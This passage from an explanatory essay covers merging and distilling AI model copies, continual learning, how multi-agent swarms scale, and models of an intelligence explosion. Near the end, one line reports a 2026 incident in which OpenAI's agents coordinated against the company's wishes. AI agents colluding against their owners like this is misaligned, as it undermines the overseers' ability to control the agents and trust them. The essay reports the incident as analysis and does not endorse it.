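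If this law held for Patel's firm, a million merged copies would do hardly better than a few dozen. Averaging removes the differences between copies, including whatever only one copy knows. However, the law assumes that all copies are weighted equally and that the weights add up to a fixed total, so it might not apply to a method that picked out rare lessons and kept them at full strength.

### Merging against training on everything

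*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison between combined models and a single model that learns everything. Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train specialists from four small models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. One group of specialists covered mathematics, following instructions and database queries. The other covered three kinds of multi-step task, including online shopping. The researchers then calculated how much of the specialists' improvement each combined model kept.

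Merging kept 99.0% with the 8-billion-weight model but 87.3% with the smallest. It kept an average of 87.9% with the three similar specialists, against 96.6% with the more varied group. Training one model on all the tasks from the start did better in seven of the eight comparisons, averaging about 99% against 92% for merging. The weakness with overlapping skills is a problem for a firm whose copies all work on the same products, although the result at 8 billion weights suggests that using a larger model may remove much of it.

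In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, with 30 billion weights, that handles both images and text. They merged five specialists, in areas such as science, reading documents and operating a computer through its screen, and tested the results on 19 benchmarks.

| Model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Shared starting model | 58.1 |
| One model fine-tuned on pooled examples | 65.9 |
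| Equal merge of the five specialists | 67.6 |
| Best single specialist | 68.4 |
| Merge followed by brief distillation | 69.8 |
| Best specialist in each area | 70.9 |

The merged model beat the model fine-tuned on pooled examples, but the comparison favored the merged model. The specialists it combined had received reinforcement learning that the pooled model had not, and two of them had started from models already trained on several areas. Before distillation, the merged model scored lower than every specialist in that specialist's own area. In science and mathematics, it scored 67.5 and the specialist scored 72.9.

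### Distillation and shared internal states

Several leading developers prefer to combine specialists by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate them. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a see-saw effect, in which averaging weights improves one skill and degrades another, and uses five specialists as teachers instead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same approach with more than ten. The student writes its own answers, and the specialist for each subject supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. The student then adjusts its weights to match those probabilities.

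Training the student on its own answers takes much more computation than having it imitate the specialists' successful answers, and may bring little benefit. Xie and colleagues found that a student trained by imitation did about as well. For the 8-billion-weight model, training on the student's own answers took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours. With either method, the specialists have to produce or grade a great many examples, so distillation is closer to very fast teaching than to Hinton's exchange of weight changes.

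Patel also suggests sending latent representations. Between exact copies, this saves the time needed to read the full transcript but adds no information to it. In a standard language model, the internal numbers follow entirely from the weights and the text so far, so a copy that reads the transcript can reconstruct them. The files are also large. By Patel's figures, Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens. Copies that have diverged might also need a way to translate the representations.

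### Learning on the job

All of these methods assume that the copies have learned something lasting, but in most deployed systems they haven't. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and argued that it would not be solved within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed on Patel's podcast. Amodei was more hopeful that August and said Anthropic had some evidence on the question.

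Patel's reason was that ordinary jobs depend on judgment and context that people pick up as they work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that no fixed set of skills could automate even one job, since the tasks change from day to day. He expected AIs that could copy and merge all their learning to arrive in the following decade or two. His timetable is now much shorter, but in November 2026 he still thought AI was less productive because it lacked some learning abilities, and said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor.

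In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel traces much of the trouble to poor sample efficiency, meaning that models need too many examples. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models would not close the gap. In the usual formula,

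loss = E + A/P^α + B/D^β,

P is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. In a well-balanced model, the last two terms are about the same size. Making the model infinitely large would remove the P term, so the D term could nearly double without raising the loss. Because β is about 0.28, this would reduce the data needed by a factor of about ten. Patel estimates that the gap in data between people and models is a factor of thousands to millions.

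Patel acknowledges that copying makes up for some of this, because even very wasteful training costs little per session. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton thinks models can become "hugely smarter without a lot more data" by finding and correcting contradictions among their own beliefs. He says Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, agrees. If they are right, one model could improve a great deal by thinking, without a million copies gathering experience. According to a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, however, waiting for a breakthrough in sample efficiency distracts from the large changes existing methods will bring anyway.

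Updating a model's weights after each job can weaken what it can already do, because the same weights support many skills. Xie and colleagues measured this loss when their smallest model learned multi-step tasks from larger specialist models. When it imitated the specialists' answers, it gained 99.3% of the specialists' improvement, but its scores in other subjects fell by 14.8 points on average. When it trained on its own answers, those scores fell by only 3.3 points, but it gained only 73.3% of the improvement. A firm that updated its central model every night would face some version of this choice each time.

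Notes avoid the problem because they don't change the weights, and every copy can read them at once. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes, memory files and summaries of long sessions will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Newer models are better at judging which notes are relevant, although Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, tended to bring up remembered details that were irrelevant. Notes seem well suited to facts such as a client's preferences. Patel doubts that they can pass on skills, and compares relying on them to a saxophone class in which each beginner plays once and leaves written advice for the next.

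The other substitute is a longer context window, which lets a model use more text at once. Supporters hope a model could hold six months of work in its context and never need to change its weights. Patel replies that the memory required keeps growing, and that people learn by compressing experience rather than keeping all of it at hand.

Periodic retraining does put new knowledge into the weights, but it works best for lessons that many users have in common. The coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model from more than 400 million requests a day, and all of them help it learn which suggested edits programmers accept. Patel knew of no deployed model that learned different things for different users in this way, since one user's sessions contain too little data.

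Patel considers on-policy self-distillation a promising way around this. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context becomes the teacher, and the same model without it becomes the student. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, so that the useful part of the session moves into the weights. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work with someone for a week and then, if the person approves, pass on what it learned to the base model. Merging would then mean distilling from many such teachers at once, much as DeepSeek does with its specialists. But DeepSeek's teachers have had extensive training in broad subjects, while each of Patel's would have had only a week's experience in a single office.

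## Measurements of many AI agents working in parallel

Developers can use copying without continual learning. Companies already sell swarms, in which many copies of a model work on one task at the same time, and researchers have begun to measure the effect of adding copies. The published measurements mostly cover small teams, but the best-known success involved 10,000 agents.

### What ten times as many agents are worth

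In *Swarm Scaling*, a post quoted at length in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord treats a swarm of agents as another way to spend inference compute. In the case he examined, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so by running in parallel they could in theory finish in about half the time for twice the money.

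More generally, Ord found that ten times as many agents gain as much as one agent using three to five times as many tokens. This gives a simple rule:

N agents working together ≈ one agent working N^λ times as long.

If λ were 1, dividing the work would lose nothing, and if it were 0, extra agents would add nothing. Four agents that do the work of two give a λ of 0.5, and ten that do the work of three to five give about 0.5 to 0.7. Economists use the same exponent for human research and call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people working on a problem at the same time duplicate work and get in each other's way.

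For 10,000 agents, the rule gives 10,000^0.5 = 100 at the low end and 10,000^0.7 ≈ 630 at the high end. Between 94% and 99% of the tokens would then go to duplication and coordination (the parallelization penalty). This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, because OpenAI's published tests stop at about 16 agents, and the exponent λ may well change between 16 and 10,000.

In some work, λ changes much sooner. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents building applications, where the tokens used per agent were lowest at about eight agents. With a constant λ, tokens per agent would keep falling as the team grew. If tokens per agent are a fair measure of time, as Ord assumes, adding agents beyond about eight made these projects slower.

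The penalty also applies only to agents that share a problem. A million copies answering a million unrelated customers don't interfere with each other's work, so λ is close to 1 for much of the routine work in Patel's automated firm. Karnofsky's 300 million copies could do 300 million separate jobs, but if they all worked on one problem, Ord's range implies they would achieve only 17,000 to 860,000 times as much as one copy.

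### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total compute, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that talked to each other, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. Across 260 combinations of model, team and task, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect varied greatly between combinations.

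| Task | Single agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In the crafting game, one agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the stone to the grid and make the wall in three steps. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up compute they needed for planning. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator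 then combined their findings.

The financial result is better than Ord's rule allows. With any λ below 1, a team should do worse than one agent with the same number of tokens, because dividing the work always wastes some of them. But a lone agent reading one source after another may never read enough of them. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a similar case, a security audit of 512 source files containing about 2.4 million tokens. Doubleword, which makes the swarm software it was testing, concludes that a swarm can beat one long-context agent on both cost and output when the work splits into many separate parts. Each worker needs only its own part in its context.

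Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. The workplace tasks are a partial exception, but the tendency makes sense because a capable agent leaves a team less to add, while the work of coordinating remains. The experiment used models from 2025, which are much weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, today's models need teams less for these tasks, though developers can now give teams much harder ones.

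### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, and the question became one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI settled it in September 2026. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an internal system, that a singularity can form in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

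The system's 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, Patel calculates that one person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to get through that many tokens. Patel was surprised that the parallelization penalty wasn't larger, but he calculated the 4,000 years without including any penalty. With a penalty at Ord's rates, the agents would have done the equivalent of 40 to 250 years of one person's full-time thinking. A single agent working at the same pace, about 13 million tokens every 88 hours, would have needed between one and six years to do the same work.

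Brown describes a swarm as a way to make a model think more without making its user wait three years for the answer. A swarm is less efficient than one long chain of thought because no agent has the whole context. 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, which contains a longer transcript of the interview in Chinese, gives Brown's figures for GPT-5.6. On some benchmarks, four agents finished twice as fast at twice the cost, and 16 were somewhat less efficient. These figures match Ord's, but they may not be independent support because both sets may come from the same tests. Brown expects mathematics to divide fairly well among agents and web research to divide very well. Ten thousand agents writing a novel would probably gain almost nothing, which is similar to Bostrom's view of an office full of hack writers.

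OpenAI does not know how large the penalty was for Navier–Stokes, because it has not run the problem with just one agent. Brown points out that such a run would provide only one data point, and that a proper series of tests with thousands of agents would cost too much. Brown suggests testing 64, then 128, then 256 agents first.

Brown gives the multi-agent setup less than 10% of the credit for the proof. In Brown's account, OpenAI succeeded because it had trained a very strong general model that could work for a long time, and the swarm got more attention because it was new and eye-catching. Brown knows the system far better than outside commentators do, but the percentage is hard to interpret because there is no obvious way to divide credit between the model and the number of copies when the result depended on both. Ten thousand copies of a much weaker model would probably have failed, and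 one copy of the strong model might have taken years.

Brown's own forecast allows for some contribution from the swarm. Brown estimates that the mathematical tasks models can do, measured by how long they take a person, have become about ten times longer each year, from school problems that take five seconds to International Mathematical Olympiad problems that take 100 minutes. Extending that trend, Brown expected a model to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2028. Either the new model was well ahead of the trend or the swarm made up some of the difference, and only the experiment with a single agent could distinguish these explanations.

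### Whether swarms buy speed or ability

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the main benefit of adding AI agents is solving many problems sooner. The gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. Naam finds the measured gains far smaller than those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Millions or even billions of copies of today's models would therefore be unlikely to make one breakthrough after another on the hardest problems.

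One of Naam's figures comes from inside OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If this measured λ, the value would be about 0.1, well below Ord's range. But experiments also need chips, which running more agents does not supply, and researchers may have spent the extra tokens planning or analysing each experiment more carefully. The figure is good evidence that thinking is not the only thing in short supply at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that agents coordinate badly.

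The best reply to Naam is that speed can amount to ability on a hard problem. If one copy of a model would need six years to find a proof, a swarm that finds it in a weekend has done something no single copy could do in that time. This reply applies only to problems that one copy would eventually solve. If a copy would never come up with the necessary idea, 10,000 copies would make more attempts but share the same blind spots. Naam's argument is strong for such problems, which may include the breakthroughs that self-improvement would need.

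Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, responds in his introduction that he isn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. He may be right about AI progress as a whole, but in saying so he concedes Naam's point about copies.

Better coordination could also raise λ. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many multi-agent systems depended on elaborate prompts and predicts that developers will train agents to cooperate instead. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2.5, has trained a coordinator for its swarm. By Moonshot's figures, which Doubleword quotes, the swarm scored 78.4 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, against 60.6 for a single agent, and cut the waiting time by a factor of 4.5. Web search is close to the best case for a swarm, so these results are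 weak evidence about research in general, but Clark also expects larger returns as developers learn to coordinate agents. Patel claims that copies remove conflicts of interest inside a firm, but copies can also cooperate closely on something their owner doesn't want, as in the 2026 incident, discussed by Brown in 许's transcript, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated against the company's wishes.

### Millions of automated researchers

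Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on λ. AI 2027, the scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over the research that produces better AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, deals with the dangers and opportunities that would follow from such an explosion. In a standard growth model of research, let A be the quality of AI software and R the number of researchers working at once. Then

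growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β,

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets the same chips run more researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A makes further progress about 7% faster, and the process accelerates. If β is 0.7, each doubling makes progress about 7% slower.

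Economists can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the history of human research by comparing how fast technology improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. That estimate applies to AI only if swarms lose about as much to duplication as human teams do. Clark quotes Ord as saying he had hoped λ would be lower for AI agents, which would have made an explosion less likely, but that it apparently isn't.

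Under the same formula, an increase in thinking speed is worth more than an equal increase in the number of copies. AI 2027's compute forecast has a leading company running about a million copies at 50 times human speed. If they replaced 1,000 human researchers, the thousandfold increase in numbers would be worth a factor of about 32 to 126. The fiftyfold increase in speed would be worth the full 50, because a copy that thinks faster keeps all its context and doesn't have to share the work. To get another factor of 50 from numbers alone, the company would need 270 to 2,500 times as many copies.

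However, adding more AI agents or making them think faster can't make a training run finish 50 times sooner. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the standard models wrongly assume that enough researchers can make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

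The simulation in *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) allows a rough estimate of this limit for AI research. Chai represents a research project as a network of about 723 steps in 17 layers, where each step builds on at least one step in the layer above and can't start until that step is finished. If every step took one unit of time, one agent would need 723 units and an unlimited number of agents would need 17, so the greatest possible speed-up would be 723 ÷ 17, or about 43. In Chai's model the deeper steps take longer and there are fewer of them, which lowers the limit.

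Chai fitted the network to two real searches in which AI looked for better ways to train models, one for language and one for images. In the language search, the best recipe was 94% of the way down its chain of steps. A swarm that guessed the right branches could skip many of the search's 723 steps, but it would still have to work through nearly the whole chain to reach that recipe.

Brown similarly distinguishes mathematics, which is limited almost entirely by thinking, from AI research, where experiments often have to wait for earlier results. Brown doesn't expect AI to make research a hundred times faster overnight, but says that even a threefold speed-up would be enormous because progress is already exponential. Brown says the actual speed-up could be as low as 50% or as high as tenfold.

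Trammell thinks the limit can move, because better simulators, faster chips or better software for agent teams would let more researchers work usefully at once. Trammell calls these "parallelization technology". If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the explosion happens as the standard models predict. If it improves more slowly but still faster than AI itself, the explosion is slower. If it only just keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automating research may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

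Trammell expects a large one-time gain from the switch to AI researchers, because copies are easier to coordinate than people. But copies share their biases. In Trammell's example, Einstein and Niels Bohr together might have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. Trammell suggests measuring this limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which agents begin to repeat each other's work.

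### Whether AI research has already sped up

The evidence from the leading companies is mixed. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its extensive use of AI in research probably caused most of the acceleration.

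A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Both findings could be right, since they concern different companies and measure progress differently. DeepMind's position may also have changed. In late November, The News International reported that DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

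METR's finding is the better evidence that AI can speed up AI research, because it comes from an outside organization that looked for the cause. Anthropic ran both more agents and better ones during the year, so the finding doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. If running more agents alone had doubled the pace, Ord's range implies that the company would have needed 2.7 to 4 times as much research effort. Spending on agents can grow much faster than that. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from spending about $1,000 a day each to more than $7,000 over one summer.

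Patel's essay uses METR's finding in its case for superintelligence by 2030, but its main argument is an analogy with mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. Patel expects similar progress in AI research because it also has goals that a computer can check, such as whether a new recipe makes training cheaper. Patel quotes Ord's objection that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts that this is a serious gap in mathematics, but replies that AI companies mostly want recipes that work and have made a decade of progress without much new theory.

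Progress since 2023 has come mostly from better models, each able to do things that no number of its predecessors could, and Brown's account of the Navier–Stokes proof supports that reading. Copying matters more for the next step. Patel expects automated researchers to make so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field soon afterwards. He thinks a lot of AI research consists of combining existing ideas, and cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Many copies could try such combinations at once, each on a small training run. But they would have to share the chips, and whenever one discovery depended on another, the other copies would have to wait for the result.
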